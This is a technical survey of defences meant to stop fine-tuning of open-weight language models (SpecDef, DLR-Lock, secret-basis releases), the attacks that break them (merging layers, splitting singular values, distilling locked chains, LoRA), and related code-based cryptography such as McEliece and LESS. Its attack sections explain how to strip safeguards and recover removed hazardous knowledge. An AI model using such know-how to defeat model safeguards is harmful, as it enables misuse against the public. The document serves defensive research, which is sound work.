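Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, present a method called SpecDef, short for spectral deformation. It exploits a weakness of gradient descent, which adjusts the weights θ in small steps that reduce the loss ℓ, a measure of the model's errors:

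θ ← θ − η∇ℓ(θ).

The learning rate η sets the size of the steps. If the loss curves sharply in some direction, a large step overshoots the minimum and lands higher on the other side. When the curvature is at most L, a learning rate of 1/L is safe, but training can diverge above 2/L. A single direction of high curvature therefore forces small steps in every direction, including flat ones where training needs large steps.

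The Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, describes the loss's curvature. L is at least as large as the Hessian's largest singular value. Rosati and colleagues prove that this singular value is at least as large as the largest singular value of a suitable weight matrix, multiplied by factors that depend on the neighbouring layers and on how well their directions align. Unless those factors are close to zero, a defender can increase the curvature by enlarging the singular values of the weights.

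To do this without changing the function, SpecDef takes the SVD of a layer, W = UΣVᵀ, and multiplies the top few singular values by a large number α to get Σ̃. It then replaces W with two linear layers, first W̃ and then a compensating layer C:

W̃ = UΣ̃Vᵀ and C = UΣΣ̃⁻¹Uᵀ.

Their product is CW̃ = UΣΣ̃⁻¹Σ̃Vᵀ = W, so the outputs stay the same.

For example, let W = [[2, 0], [0, 1]] and α = 1,000, and enlarge only the top singular value. The published layers are

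W̃ = [[2000, 0], [0, 1]] and C = [[0.001, 0], [0, 1]].

Suppose fine-tuning should turn the 2 into a 3 and the 1 into a 2, and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors. With the original layer, gradient descent with η = 1 gets both entries right in one step. With the published layers, the first entry is the product 0.001 × 2,000. Raising the 0.001 by t raises the product by 2,000t, so the loss's curvature in that direction is 2,000², or 4 million, and η has to stay below 5 × 10⁻⁷. With η at half that limit, the second entry takes about 1.1 million steps to get halfway from 1 to 2.

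Computers also store weights with limited precision, so very small updates have no effect. Many language models stop learning when the learning rate is below about 10⁻⁶. The defender can choose α so large that every stable learning rate is below this threshold.

### Results against ordinary training

Rosati and colleagues tested SpecDef on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from which other researchers had removed hazardous biological knowledge. They enlarged the top 25 singular values in five randomly chosen layers and then fine-tuned the model on questions about the removed knowledge. Without SpecDef, the model reached 60% accuracy on held-out questions after 20 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With α = 10,000, every run diverged at all five learning rates, typically within about ten steps, and accuracy stayed near 20%. Each of ten earlier defences failed at one or more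 of these learning rates. SpecDef did little harm to the published model, whose benchmark scores changed by at most one percentage point even with α = 1 billion.

In these tests, a run "diverged" if the model's perplexity on ordinary text doubled. Rosati and colleagues stopped such runs and counted them as successes for the defence, since an attacker wants a working model. The results therefore show that ordinary training recipes break the protected model, but not how long a gentler recipe would take. The theory does not determine this either, because its formulas give a number of steps that is always enough for a given L, and a particular network might need fewer.

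Rosati and colleagues tried three optimisers designed to handle uneven curvature, and none overcame SpecDef. Even the best of them, Muon, diverged in every run at α = 100,000.

A multiplier that is too small can help the attacker. In a second test, the model was trained to answer harmful questions at the lowest learning rate. An unprotected model needed 293 steps to reach the target score. With α = 10,000, some runs diverged, but the others reached the target within about 20 steps. The usual optimiser, Adam, adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so its steps do not shrink when the singular values grow. Each step then changes the model's outputs more, which speeds up training unless it makes the run diverge. At α = 1 million, all runs diverged.

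Rosati and colleagues recommend SpecDef only where there is no determined adversary, for instance to keep users from removing safeguards by accident. Even then, it also blocks harmless fine-tuning.

### Multiplying the layers back together

An informed attacker can undo SpecDef with one matrix multiplication per layer. In the example,

CW̃ = [[0.001, 0], [0, 1]] · [[2000, 0], [0, 1]] = [[2, 0], [0, 1]],

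which is the original layer. This works for any α. It restores the original training speed and even makes the model smaller, because the compensating layers disappear.

Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could merge the layers in this way. They did not try to disguise the layers because they had found a more general attack, which would work even if the attacker could not merge them. This attack splits a matrix with large singular values into several matrices with smaller ones. For instance, a singular value of 1 million can be split across three layers, each with a singular value of 100. In general, if M is the largest singular value in any of n weight matrices, the attacker can reduce the maximum to M^(1/k) by inserting at most (k − 1)n linear layers.

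The model's size thus grows linearly with k, while the k the attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of α. In the test below, Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to a single layer of the Llama model. The entries are the numbers of training steps needed to reach 60% accuracy, which took 80 steps without SpecDef.

| Layers added by the attacker | α = 10⁵ | α = 10⁶ | α = 10⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
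| 0 | Diverged | Diverged | Diverged |
| 1 | 130 | Diverged | Diverged |
| 2 | 80 | 100 | Diverged |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

With one added layer, splitting α evenly gives each layer a multiplier of about 316 for α = 10⁵ and 1,000 for α = 10⁶. Training worked in every case with a multiplier of 316 or less per layer and failed in every case with 1,000 or more.

The attack requires more computation when the defender changes the whole model. Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef with α = 10 million to nearly all the layers of a small language model, which increased its size from 360 million to 876 million parameters. The attacker then needed about 5 billion parameters to restore normal training, and each step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

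An attack can take less effort than these figures indicate. Rosati and colleagues consider such attacks unlikely, but merging SpecDef's layers takes almost no computation. The theorem gives an upper limit on the number of layers the attacker has to add, and it concerns the singular values of the weights, not the training time. In the two-by-two example, splitting the 2,000 into two factors of about 45 does not remove the steepest direction, because the output is still 2,000 times as sensitive to the 0.001 in the compensating layer. The attacker would also have to freeze or rescale that layer. The evidence that splitting restores fast training is therefore experimental.

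### Which methods the limit covers

The limit applies to methods that keep the network's outputs the same to within a small error ε and can raise the Hessian's largest singular value above any level the defender chooses. Rosati and colleagues prove that such a method must work by changing the weight matrices, because nothing else in the network can make the curvature arbitrarily large. The attacker can then split those matrices to reduce their singular values.

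The proof assumes a feed-forward network with bounded inputs. The nonlinear functions must act on each entry separately, and their first and second derivatives must be at most about 1 in absolute value. Rosati and colleagues argue less formally that the result extends to attention and normalisation layers.

Parts of their paper state the conclusion more broadly, as a limit on every method that slows convergence. But the theorems do not cover defences that slow training without raising the curvature. Most earlier defences seem to be of this kind, since the models they protect have nearly the same singular values as an unprotected model. Rosati and colleagues suspect that these defences make the loss unusually flat in the directions that matter, so that training makes little progress. They broke several of them by using SpecDef itself, with α = 10, to make the loss steeper. A model protected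 by one such defence, RepNoise, had not reached 60% accuracy after 510 steps, but reached it in 26 with the steeper loss.

The limit also does not cover a defence that replaces parts of the network with a different architecture, which is the approach of DLR-Lock.

### From exact transformations to trained replacements

Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* that function-preserving transformations alone cannot lock a model. The known transformations follow simple patterns, which an informed attacker can detect and reverse with negligible computation. For example, the SVD method undoes scheduled rotations.

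Such a transformation can badly disrupt training until someone reverses it. Sakamoto and colleagues show that multiplying one of two matrices by a and dividing the other by a increases the ratio of the steepest to the flattest curvature by a factor of about a⁴, which is 100 million for a = 100. In their small test, plain gradient descent either diverged or stalled far from the solution. Adam still converged, though more slowly.

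Sakamoto and colleagues then consider defences that the developer trains into the weights. They write that, even if the attacker knows the method, "exact unlearning requires solving a hard optimization problem". This is an observation about how such problems usually behave, not a proof. They do not define "hard", specify a distribution of instances or give a reduction from a problem that is believed to be hard. An attacker would not need exact unlearning, because any weights that are easy to fine-tune would do.

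Another of their experiments shows why it is risky to infer hardness from failed optimisation. They used gradient descent to search for new weights for a small image classifier. The new weights had to compute the same function as the original ones but lie far from them or have much higher curvature. The search failed at all 29 settings of the trade-off between these aims and at all three learning rates. Yet simple algebra produces such weights immediately, by multiplying one layer by a constant and dividing the next by the same constant.

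Sakamoto and colleagues conclude from this experiment that defenders cannot rely on optimisation to find weights that resist optimisation. They therefore chose a different obstacle, the memory that training requires. A network that is only being run can discard each layer's result once the next layer has used it. Training has to keep these results, or recompute them, to work out how each weight affected the loss.

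### How DLR-Lock works

DLR-Lock replaces each feed-forward layer with a long chain of thin ones. If h_i is the vector that enters link i of the chain, the link computes

h_{i+1} = h_i + a_i U_i φ(V_i norm(h_i)),

where a_i is a trained number, φ is a nonlinear function and norm rescales the vector to a standard size. V_i reduces the d entries of the vector to r, and U_i expands them back to d. In Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, d is 1,024. With r = 32, a chain of 141 links has about as many parameters as the original layer. For each token, training has to store about 3,100 numbers per link, or roughly 440,000 for the chain.

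No formula turns the original layer into such a chain, so the developer first trains each chain separately to imitate the layer it replaces, then trains all the chains together to reproduce the whole model's outputs. This takes far more work than a rotation and slightly changes the function the model computes. The attacker has no exact inverse to compute.

The model also loses some ability. Qwen3-0.6B's MMLU score fell from 40.3% to 36.8%, and Qwen3-8B's fell from 73.0% to 58.1%. Sakamoto and colleagues attribute the larger loss partly to training the 8B model's chains on no more text than the smaller models' chains. When they tripled the joint training in a test of the 0.6B model, its perplexity on encyclopaedia text returned to the original level.

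### How much DLR-Lock costs an attacker

Sakamoto and colleagues consider a model locked by a factor κ if reaching any given performance on a new task takes at least κ times as many resources as it would with the original model, even if the attacker uses the most efficient feasible strategy. The definition is suitably demanding, but their proof covers only one strategy, ordinary fine-tuning that keeps all the intermediate results in memory. For that strategy, κ grows at least in proportion to d/r, which is 32 for the 0.6B model. The proof assumes that the locked model needs no fewer training tokens, that memory limits the speed of training and that the feed-forward layers take up most of the memory.

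The proof does not cover gradient checkpointing, a standard technique that discards most intermediate results during training and recomputes them when needed. In its simplest form, this adds about a third to the arithmetic, so the memory obstacle alone hinders this attacker much less than the factor of 32 suggests.

In the experiments, the locked models were harder to fine-tune even when the attacker used checkpointing. On encyclopaedia text, the locked 0.6B model needed 4.8 times as many tokens as the original to reach its best loss. Including the recomputation that checkpointing requires, it took at least 6.4 times as much arithmetic. The corresponding factor for the 1.7B model was 13.3. Fine-tuning took 109 times as long for the 0.6B model and 189 times as long for the 1.7B model, but these figures overstate the slowdown for an attacker because the code was unoptimised.

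Results varied with the task. Sakamoto and colleagues also trained and locked their own models, which had up to 8 billion parameters. When they fine-tuned these models to classify film reviews as positive or negative, the locked and unlocked models reached 90% accuracy in about the same number of steps. The locked models still took 15 to 29 times as long because each step was slower.

The length of the chain does not explain why the locked models need more tokens. Sakamoto and colleagues shortened the chains in their own 1.7B model from 142 links to a single wide one, and the model's loss on encyclopaedia text still levelled off at about the same point. They think the cause is the mismatch between the old and new architectures. Alternatively, weights trained to imitate a layer may be harder to improve than weights from ordinary training. Retraining a layer of the original design in the same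 way would help tell these explanations apart.

Attackers could also try LoRA, a popular method that freezes the original weights and trains low-rank updates to them. When LoRA was applied to the attention layers of the locked 0.6B model, its best loss was 2.64, while full fine-tuning reached 2.50 on the locked model and 2.34 on the unlocked one. LoRA doesn't avoid the chains, because the training signal has to pass back through them to reach the earlier attention layers.

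The most serious attack reverses the locking procedure by training ordinary feed-forward layers to imitate the chains. For the 0.6B model, this took 7.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, not counting those used to run the locked model to produce examples, compared with 6.3 × 10¹⁸ for locking it. The attack took about 50 times as much compute as fine-tuning the original model once. If fine-tuning the locked model takes 6.4 times as much compute as usual, unlocking it first saves compute after about ten tasks. One attacker could also unlock the model and share the result with everyone else.

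Sakamoto and colleagues call their figure a lower bound on the resources needed for recovery, because the recovered model was still improving when they stopped, but the bound applies only to the procedure they tried. They gave the attacker the same text that the developer had used for locking, and found that other text made recovery less efficient. They did not test an attack that unlocks only some of the layers. The paper does not rule out a better method that needs far fewer resources.

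### The edit-forgery game

Choi's *Secret Coordinates* has a narrower goal than a general lock and can therefore prove more. The developer publishes weights in a secret basis, with the aim of making one specific kind of edit computationally demanding for anyone without the key. Some popular fine-tuning methods need little computation because they make only simple changes, such as strengthening or weakening individual hidden features, but these changes are no longer simple in the wrong basis.

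The edit-forgery game, which served earlier as an example of a security game, makes this precise. The adversary has to complete an editing task within a budget, using only edits from a fixed family 𝒰. An authorised editor, who knows the key, can undo the secret transformation, make a simple edit and apply the transformation again. Choi measures security by the ratio

(lowest cost of success within 𝒰 without the key) / (lowest cost of success with the key).

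The ratio depends on the family 𝒰, so a release can be secure against one editing tool and offer no protection against another. Security against a single family is a much weaker requirement than the usual cryptographic one, which covers every efficient attacker.

### How much of an edit remains visible

Choi's theorem concerns two linear layers that compute BAx, with d hidden features between them. The developer draws a uniformly random rotation R and publishes RA and BRᵀ. Scaling each hidden feature separately changes the function to B(I + D)Ax, where D is diagonal. In the published basis, the same edit is RDRᵀ, which usually has no zero entries. Without the key R, an adversary who can use only diagonal edits has to approximate RDRᵀ with a diagonal matrix.

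The best diagonal approximation simply copies the diagonal of RDRᵀ. If the entries of D add up to zero, so that D is "trace-free", the diagonal contains on average a fraction

2/(d + 2)

of the edit's energy, meaning the sum of the squares of all its entries. For d = 4,096, this is about 0.05%.

With two features, one can check this directly. Let D = [[1, 0], [0, −1]], and let R be a rotation by an angle t. Then

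RDRᵀ = [[cos 2t, sin 2t], [sin 2t, −cos 2t]].

The diagonal contains a fraction cos² 2t of the energy, which averages ½ over all angles, as the formula predicts for d = 2.

For the general proof, let s₁, …, s_d be the diagonal entries of D. Entry i on the diagonal of RDRᵀ is s₁x₁² + … + s_dx_d², where x is row i of R and therefore a uniformly random vector of length 1. The average of x_a⁴ is 3/(d(d + 2)), and the average of x_a²x_b² is 1/(d(d + 2)) when a ≠ b. Because the s_a sum to zero, the sum of s_as_b over all pairs with a ≠ b is minus the sum of the s_a². The average square of each diagonal entry is therefore (3 − 1)/(d(d + 2)) times the energy of D. Adding these averages over the d diagonal entries gives 2/(d + 2) times the energy of D.

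The proof shows that diagonal edits in the published basis are poor approximations, however long the adversary spends choosing them. It needs no assumption about hard problems, but it also doesn't bound the computation an attack would require.

The trace-free condition matters because R cannot hide a change that affects all features equally. If D = μI, then RDRᵀ is also μI, so an adversary can still make the uniform part of any edit.

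Choi also considers edits confined to one block of features, such as an attention head. If a rotation thoroughly mixed H equal blocks, an edit confined to one block of the published weights should capture only about 1/H of the original edit. This estimate comes from counting dimensions, and simulations agree with it. But a real attention layer generally permits only rotations within each head, which provide no protection of this kind because they turn an edit to one head into another edit to the same head.

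### Why low-rank updates still work

A rotation spreads an edit over the whole matrix but does not change its rank. Suppose the authorised editor wants to switch off one of 4,096 hidden features. With the key, the editor only has to change one number. In the published basis, the same edit is −rrᵀ, where r is the column of the rotation matrix R for that feature. This matrix has about 16.8 million entries, almost all non-zero, but its rank is still 1.

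An adversary using LoRA can represent this edit with two vectors, or 8,192 numbers. An edit to s features has a rank of at most s and takes about 2ds numbers to represent. A rank-16 update, which is small for LoRA, can therefore reproduce any edit to 16 features. In Choi's simulations, LoRA updates captured the whole edit once their rank reached the edit's rank. The adversary does not have to find R first, because training can find a suitable update directly.

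Full fine-tuning also gets around the secret basis. Choi leaves the question of whether attackers can recover the basis itself to future work. When a closely related public model exists, the Procrustes method described earlier is an obvious way to attempt this.

### Slow training and hard inversion

A transformation can make a model slow to train without being hard to invert, and vice versa. With SpecDef, for example, ordinary training fails, but inverting the transformation takes one matrix multiplication per layer.

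A uniformly random rotation has the opposite properties. It can hide the original basis even from an attacker with unlimited computing power, as explained earlier, yet it does not slow down plain gradient descent at all. The gradient with respect to RA is R times the gradient with respect to A, so each step on the published weights is a rotated copy of the step on the original ones, and the loss is the same throughout. (Adam treats each weight separately, so its path can change.)

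Choi's report also includes a version that replaces R with an invertible matrix S. If S stretches some directions much more than others, training slows down for the same reason as with SpecDef. The attacker can again multiply the two layers together, or factor their product into a better-balanced pair.

A proof that a published model resists fine-tuning would have to cover every efficient way of producing a good fine-tuned model, including ways that never recover the original weights. Even setting aside the limits on hiding anything in a program that people can run freely, such a proof could guarantee at most that fine-tuning takes about as much computation as training a new model. The developer trained the model in a feasible amount of time, and an attacker with similar data could do the same. The proof therefore could not establish hardness in the usual cryptographic sense, where the computation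 needed for an attack grows faster than any fixed power of the security parameter.

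## Secret matrices in code-based cryptography

Choi's secret basis lets anyone run a model, but only the key holder can easily make certain edits. Robert McEliece's 1978 cryptosystem, the oldest based on error-correcting codes, is similar. The key holder multiplies a structured matrix by secret matrices and publishes the result. Anyone can encrypt with the published matrix, but decrypting requires the hidden structure.

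### McEliece's disguised matrix

An error-correcting code turns a message of k symbols into a longer codeword of n symbols, so that the recipient can correct a few errors. In a linear code, the sender multiplies the message m, a row vector, by a k × n generator matrix G. For most choices of G, nobody knows a fast way to correct many errors, but a few families of codes have an algebraic structure that makes correcting them easy.

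McEliece's key holder takes G from such a family, the binary Goppa codes, and draws a random invertible matrix S and a random permutation matrix P. The public key is

G′ = SGP.

The sender computes mG′ and flips t randomly chosen bits. The key holder undoes P, which moves the errors without adding any, then corrects them with the fast method for G. This gives mS, and multiplying by S⁻¹ gives m.

For a small example with bits, let G have the rows 11100 and 00111, which generate a code that can correct one error. Let S add the second row to the first, and let P swap the first and third columns. G′ then has the rows 01111 and 10011. To send m = (1, 0), the sender takes the first row of G′, 01111, and flips one bit, say the second, to get 00111. The key holder swaps the columns back to get 10011. The nearest codeword is 11011, the sum of both rows of G, so mS = (1, 1), and undoing S gives m =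 (1, 0).

G′ looks much like a weight matrix after a defender has mixed its rows and shuffled its columns. But S hides nothing by itself, so any secrecy has to come from P and the choice of G. Gaussian elimination brings G′ to reduced row echelon form, which is the same for every S. Elimination removes the key from attention weights in the same way.

According to *The syzygy distinguisher* (Randriambololona, 2024), the usual security proof assumes both that no efficient algorithm can tell the disguised Goppa code from a random code and that correcting errors in a random code is hard. The proof is a short reduction. An attacker who could decrypt under G′ but not under a random matrix could be used to tell the two apart, and an attacker who could decrypt under both could decode a random code.

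The assumption that random codes are hard to decode is well supported. Decoding is NP-hard in the worst case, and the average case is close to LPN. Eugene Prange's 1962 attack guesses k positions that contain no errors, like the basic attack on LPN. The smallest parameter set of Classic McEliece, the modern version of McEliece's cryptosystem, has n = 3,488, k = 2,720 and t = 64, so a random guess succeeds about once in 2¹⁴³ tries. Dozens of later papers have improved on Prange's method, but Randriambololona notes that the leading constant in the exponent has not changed.

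No reduction supports the assumption that the disguise works. Randriambololona calls it "quite ad hoc" and says that its only virtue was having survived.

### How Reed–Solomon codes gave themselves away

Harald Niederreiter suggested in 1986 using generalised Reed–Solomon codes, which correct more errors for their size. Their codewords have the form

(y₁f(x₁), …, y_nf(x_n)),

where f is any polynomial of degree below k, the points x_j are distinct, and the multipliers y_j are non-zero. The points and multipliers are secret. A permutation P only lists them in another order, so it adds no protection.

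Vladimir Sidelnikov and Sergey Shestakov showed in 1992 how to find a working set of points and multipliers in polynomial time. The attacker first row-reduces the public matrix. The first row now has zeros in columns 2 to k, so its polynomial must be a constant times (X − x₂)(X − x₃)…(X − x_k). The second row's polynomial has x₁ in place of x₂. When the attacker divides the first row by the second in a later column j, the multiplier and all the shared factors cancel, which leaves

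c(x_j − x₂)/(x_j − x₁)

for some constant c. Many keys produce the same code, so the attacker can choose three of the points almost freely. Those choices determine c, and each remaining column then gives its own point. Comparing the first row with the other rows gives x₃ to x_k, and linear equations give the multipliers.

With k = 2, points (0, 1, 2, 5) and multipliers (1, 3, 4, 2) modulo 11, row reduction gives the rows (1, 0, 7, 3) and (0, 1, 10, 7), whatever S was. The ratios in the last two columns are 7/10 = 4 and 3/7 = 2. The attacker sets the first three points to 0, 1 and 2. The third column then gives 4 = c · 1/2, so c = 8, and the fourth gives 2 = 8(x₄ − 1)/x₄, so x₄ = 5.

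If the true points had been (3, 5, 7, 2), which are 3 + 2x for each x above, the public matrix would have been the same, and the attacker would still have found (0, 1, 2, 5), which work equally well for decryption.

An attacker can also recognize these codes by counting independent products of rows. For a random generator matrix, the k(k + 1)/2 entrywise products of pairs of rows are usually independent if n is large enough. In a Reed–Solomon code, the rows can be y, yx, yx², and so on, so each product is y² times a power of x, and only 2k − 1 of them are independent. With n = 100 and k = 10, the count is 19 instead of 55. Neither S nor P changes this count. According to Randriambololona, most proposals to replace Goppa codes with more convenient ones eventually failed because attackers recovered the hidden structure.

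### Goppa codes in 2026

A binary Goppa code also has secret points and multipliers, but they come from a larger field, and the code keeps only the words made entirely of bits that satisfy

c₁y₁x₁ⁱ + … + c_ny_nx_nⁱ = 0 for i = 0, …, t − 1.

Keeping only the bits hides most of the Reed–Solomon structure, and counting products fails at the sizes people use for encryption. Counting products does work for codes with k very close to n, such as those used in the signature scheme CFS. A way to distinguish these codes from random ones had been public since 2011, but the first attack on the scheme itself came in *An attack on the CFS scheme and on TII McEliece challenges* (Bardet, Lemoine and Tillich, 2026).

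Randriambololona's method counts relations among relations. Suppose a code has n = 7 and k = 4. The ten products of its rows have only seven entries each, so there are at least three linear relations among them, even if the code has no special structure. For a Reed–Solomon code with rows X₁ to X₄, the relations are

Q₁ = X₁X₃ − X₂², Q₂ = X₁X₄ − X₂X₃ and Q₃ = X₂X₄ − X₃².

These satisfy two further identities, one of which is X₁Q₃ − X₂Q₂ + X₃Q₁ = 0. Other codes of the same size and minimum distance satisfy none. Repeating this step produces higher relations, called syzygies, and counting them distinguishes Goppa codes from random ones. The method's running time is subexponential in the number of errors the code corrects, which no earlier analysis of the cryptosystem had achieved. However, the method relies on an unproved prediction about random codes, and at practical sizes it was slower than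 Prange-style decoding.

Attacks improved quickly in 2026. In June, *A Heuristic Subexponential Attack on the McEliece Cryptosystem* (Briaud, Lemoine and colleagues, 2026) described how to recover an equivalent secret key. Its abstract originally included the sentence "This breaks the scheme", which the team removed within days, according to the Classic McEliece designers' website (Classic McEliece, 2026). Hemmert solved several previously unbroken public challenge instances in *Key recovery for the McEliece cryptosystem using higher-order vanishing* (2026).

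In August, Ghoshal, Ishai and colleagues (2026) published a distinguisher that runs in time n^O(log n) and whose proof needs no heuristic assumption. It treats the columns of the public matrix as points and leaves one out. It then finds the polynomials that vanish to high order at all the other points and checks whether they also vanish at the missing one. They must in a Goppa code, but often do not in a random code. In *A New Classic McEliece Distinguisher Undercuts Generic Decoding*, Ivezic (2026) compares the estimated numbers of operations. The new distinguisher takes between 2¹¹⁴ and 2¹²⁴, depending on the parameter set, compared with 2¹⁵¹ to 2²⁸⁷ for decoding and at least 2²⁹⁸ for the best earlier structural distinguisher. The new distinguisher also needs at least 13 exabytes of memory.

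Recognising a Goppa code does not decrypt anything. The security claim for Classic McEliece has only ever been that nobody can recover a message, not that its public keys look random. Ghoshal and colleagues extend their test to decryption, but the extension is heuristic and far from feasible at the sizes used in practice.

A later key-recovery attack, revised in October and November 2026, is more serious. It takes little more computation than one run of its distinguisher, an estimated 2⁹⁰ to 2¹⁰¹ bit operations for Classic McEliece, not counting memory access. The estimate depends on unproved assumptions, but the attack solved three public challenges, two of them for the first time. If the estimate is right, every parameter set falls well short of the usual target of 2¹²⁸ operations, and the disguise no longer provides the security its designers intended, although nobody could carry out such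 an attack today.

These results came just as Classic McEliece became an international standard, through an amendment dated 5 June (ISO, 2026). In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had chosen another code-based scheme, HQC, because of McEliece's large public keys and limited interest in using it. NIST left open the possibility of a later McEliece standard based on ISO's. HQC's decoding method is public, and its security depends on the difficulty of decoding random codes of a certain regular form. Because HQC does not hide a structured code, the attacks on Goppa codes do not apply to it.

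### Recovering a hidden permutation

Nicolas Sendrier's support-splitting algorithm, published in 2000, can find P for most random codes if the attacker knows both G and G′ = SGP. For each column, it computes a signature that S and P leave unchanged, then matches columns of G and G′ that have equal signatures. Sorting hidden units by the length of their weight vectors uses the same idea.

The signatures come from the hull, the set of codewords that are perpendicular to every codeword. A random code usually has a hull so small that the algorithm can list all of it. The algorithm removes a column, counts how many words in the new hull have each possible number of non-zero entries, and uses these counts as the column's signature. It refines the signatures if several columns have the same one. Listing the hull takes too long when it is large, and the worst case is a self-dual code, which is its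 own hull.

If the hull contains only the zero vector, the matrix

Π = Gᵀ(GGᵀ)⁻¹G

exists and gives another way to find the permutation. Substituting SGP for G turns Π into PᵀΠP, so S disappears and P merely reorders the rows and columns. The attacker can start by comparing the diagonal entries.

Neural network weights are normally treated as real numbers. Over the real numbers, a non-zero vector is never perpendicular to itself, so the hull always contains only zero. For G = [[1, 0, 2], [0, 1, 3]], the diagonal of Π is 10/14, 5/14 and 13/14, whatever S is. McEliece's disguise therefore needs a finite field as well as secret matrices. If a defender applied it to an ordinary wide weight matrix, an attacker with another version of the matrix could match the columns by sorting the diagonal entries of Π, whether there were three columns or 4,096.

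### One-way group actions

In 1990, Gilles Brassard and Moti Yung proposed a general way to build cryptography on problems of this type. A group is a set of transformations that can be combined and undone, and it acts on a set of objects by turning one object into another. *General Linear Group Action on Tensors* (Ji, Qiao and colleagues, 2019) calls the action one-way if no efficient algorithm, given a random object s and t = g·s for a random transformation g, has more than a negligible probability of finding any g′ with g′·s = t.

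The attacker sees both s and t, so it can't win by answering with the identity matrix, as it could with the rotated weights in the first section. For networks, s and t would be two versions of the same weights, and finding g′ is the matching problem, which an efficient canonical form solves.

Within one class of equivalent objects, either almost every key is hard to find or none is. Suppose an algorithm works for one pair in a thousand. Given any s and t from the class, the attacker draws random h and h′ and runs the algorithm on h·s and h′·t, which are uniformly random members of the class. After about a thousand attempts, the algorithm returns some g with gh·s = h′·t, so h′⁻¹gh takes s to t. A defender who can draw keys uniformly therefore gains nothing by looking for an especially good one, and any hardness has to come from the weights.

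Ji and colleagues also define a stronger property, a pseudorandom group action, in which t looks like an object unrelated to s. Any easily computed quantity that g cannot change breaks this property, provided the quantity usually differs between unrelated objects. A function-preserving transformation can never have this property, because the attacker can run both networks on the same input and compare the outputs. The most such a transformation could offer is that an attacker who recognises two versions as equivalent still cannot find the key that connects them.

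Several early candidates failed. Brassard and Yung suggested graph isomorphism, where the secret is a renumbering of a graph's nodes, but practical programs solve it for nearly all graphs. In 2016 László Babai found an algorithm that takes only slightly longer than polynomial time in the worst case. Peter Shor's quantum algorithm solves another candidate, the discrete logarithm. Ji and colleagues conclude that designers have to consider practical, average-case, worst-case and quantum algorithms, because a problem that looks hard for one kind of algorithm can be easy for another.

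### Linear code equivalence and LESS

The signature scheme LESS uses a version of the hidden-permutation problem in which the secret matrix also multiplies each column by a non-zero number. Sendrier's method does not work on this version over the fields LESS uses. The signer publishes two codes, s and t = g·s, where g is the secret matrix, and proves knowledge of g without revealing it. The signer draws a random h and publishes h·s. Depending on a challenge, the signer must then reveal either h, which maps s to h·s, or hg⁻¹, which maps t to h·s. Each answer alone is random and reveals nothing about g. Someone without g can prepare for only one of the two challenges, so a cheater fails each round with probability 1/2. In the actual scheme, a hash function chooses the challenges and the signer answers many rounds at once.

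An attacker can use row reduction to turn any k independent columns into the identity, leaving a block A. If the attacker does this with k columns of s and the corresponding k columns of t, the two remaining blocks differ only in the order and scaling of their rows and columns, which a canonical form can usually remove. But the attacker doesn't know which columns correspond, and LESS's smallest parameter set, with n = 252 and k = 126, has about 2²⁴⁸ ways to choose k columns. The attacker can try random choices from both codes until two canonical forms match, which takes about 2¹²⁴ choices from each.

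Faster attacks have gradually reduced these numbers. Beullens (2020), in *Not enough LESS*, broke two of the three original parameter sets in about 25 seconds and 2 seconds on a laptop, and the designers chose new ones. Budroni and Esser (2026), in *One Pair to Rule Them All*, lowered the estimated security of the current sets by up to 15 bits. Every known attack on the general problem still takes exponential time.

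In October 2024, NIST moved LESS to the second round of its search for additional signature standards. Alagic, Bros and colleagues (2024) wrote in the first-round report that the scheme's underlying problem needed more analysis. *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) does not list LESS. *NIST Narrows the Field* (2026) attributes the exclusion to large public keys, slow operations, a loss of 12 to 24 bits of security, and an underlying problem with a shorter history than those of its rivals. Work on code equivalence continues, and in *LEAST Preview*, Battagliola (2026) announced plans to submit to another NIST project a scheme that would let several parties sign jointly.

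### Three-way arrays

Ji and colleagues propose an action that may be harder to invert. A 3-tensor is an array of numbers T_abc with three indices, like a stack of matrices. Three secret invertible matrices A, B and C change its basis in all three directions:

T′_ijk = Σ A_ia B_jb C_kc T_abc, summed over a, b and c.

The tensor isomorphism problem is to find such matrices, given T and T′.

This is easy with only two indices, where the transformation is T′ = ATBᵀ. Row and column elimination turns any matrix of rank r into one with r ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For [[1, 2], [3, 4]], subtracting three times the first row from the second, then twice the first column from the second, leaves 1 and −2 on the diagonal. Rescaling gives the identity. Two matrices of the same size are therefore equivalent exactly when they have the same rank, so all invertible matrices of one size are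 equivalent.

Elimination does not work for a stack of matrices because each row operation changes every matrix, so clearing an entry in one usually fills an entry in another. There are also too many classes for a short list of canonical forms. A 10 × 10 × 10 array contains 1,000 numbers and the three matrices contain only 300, so a canonical form would need at least 700 free numbers. This count does not prove that a canonical form is hard to compute, but nobody knows an efficient method.

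Most of the difficulty lies in having three unknown matrices instead of two. If the attacker knows C, they can apply it first, giving a stack of matrices T_k that must satisfy AT_kBᵀ = T′_k. With D as the inverse of Bᵀ, this becomes

AT_k = T′_kD for every k,

which is linear in the unknown entries of A and D. But trying every C for a stack of m matrices modulo q takes about q^(m²) attempts. The best average-case algorithm that Ji and colleagues describe takes q^O(m). In 2019, researchers could hope to solve closely related problems with ten 10 × 10 matrices modulo 13, but not with dimensions near 100, even though such an array takes up only a few megabytes.

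Tensor isomorphism is at least as hard in the worst case as graph isomorphism and the hidden-permutation problem for codes, because both reduce to it. For use in cryptography, it must also be hard for random arrays, and the evidence for this is that attacks have failed.

The signature scheme MEDS relies on the same problem, called matrix code equivalence. Its codewords are matrices, and the key holder replaces every codeword X with AXB. Stacking a basis of the code gives a three-way array, and the choice of basis supplies the third matrix. *Digital signature schemes based on code equivalence and syndrome decoding* (2026) also writes the problem in McEliece's form. When each codeword is written as one long row, the public matrix is the row-reduced form of G₀(Aᵀ ⊗ B). Here P is replaced by Aᵀ ⊗ B, which contains every product of an entry of Aᵀ and an entry of B.

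Neither MEDS nor ALTEQ, which uses a more symmetric kind of three-way array, advanced past NIST's first round. Persichetti (2023) reported for the LESS team that an attack technique used against both schemes during that round also works, with changes, against LESS.

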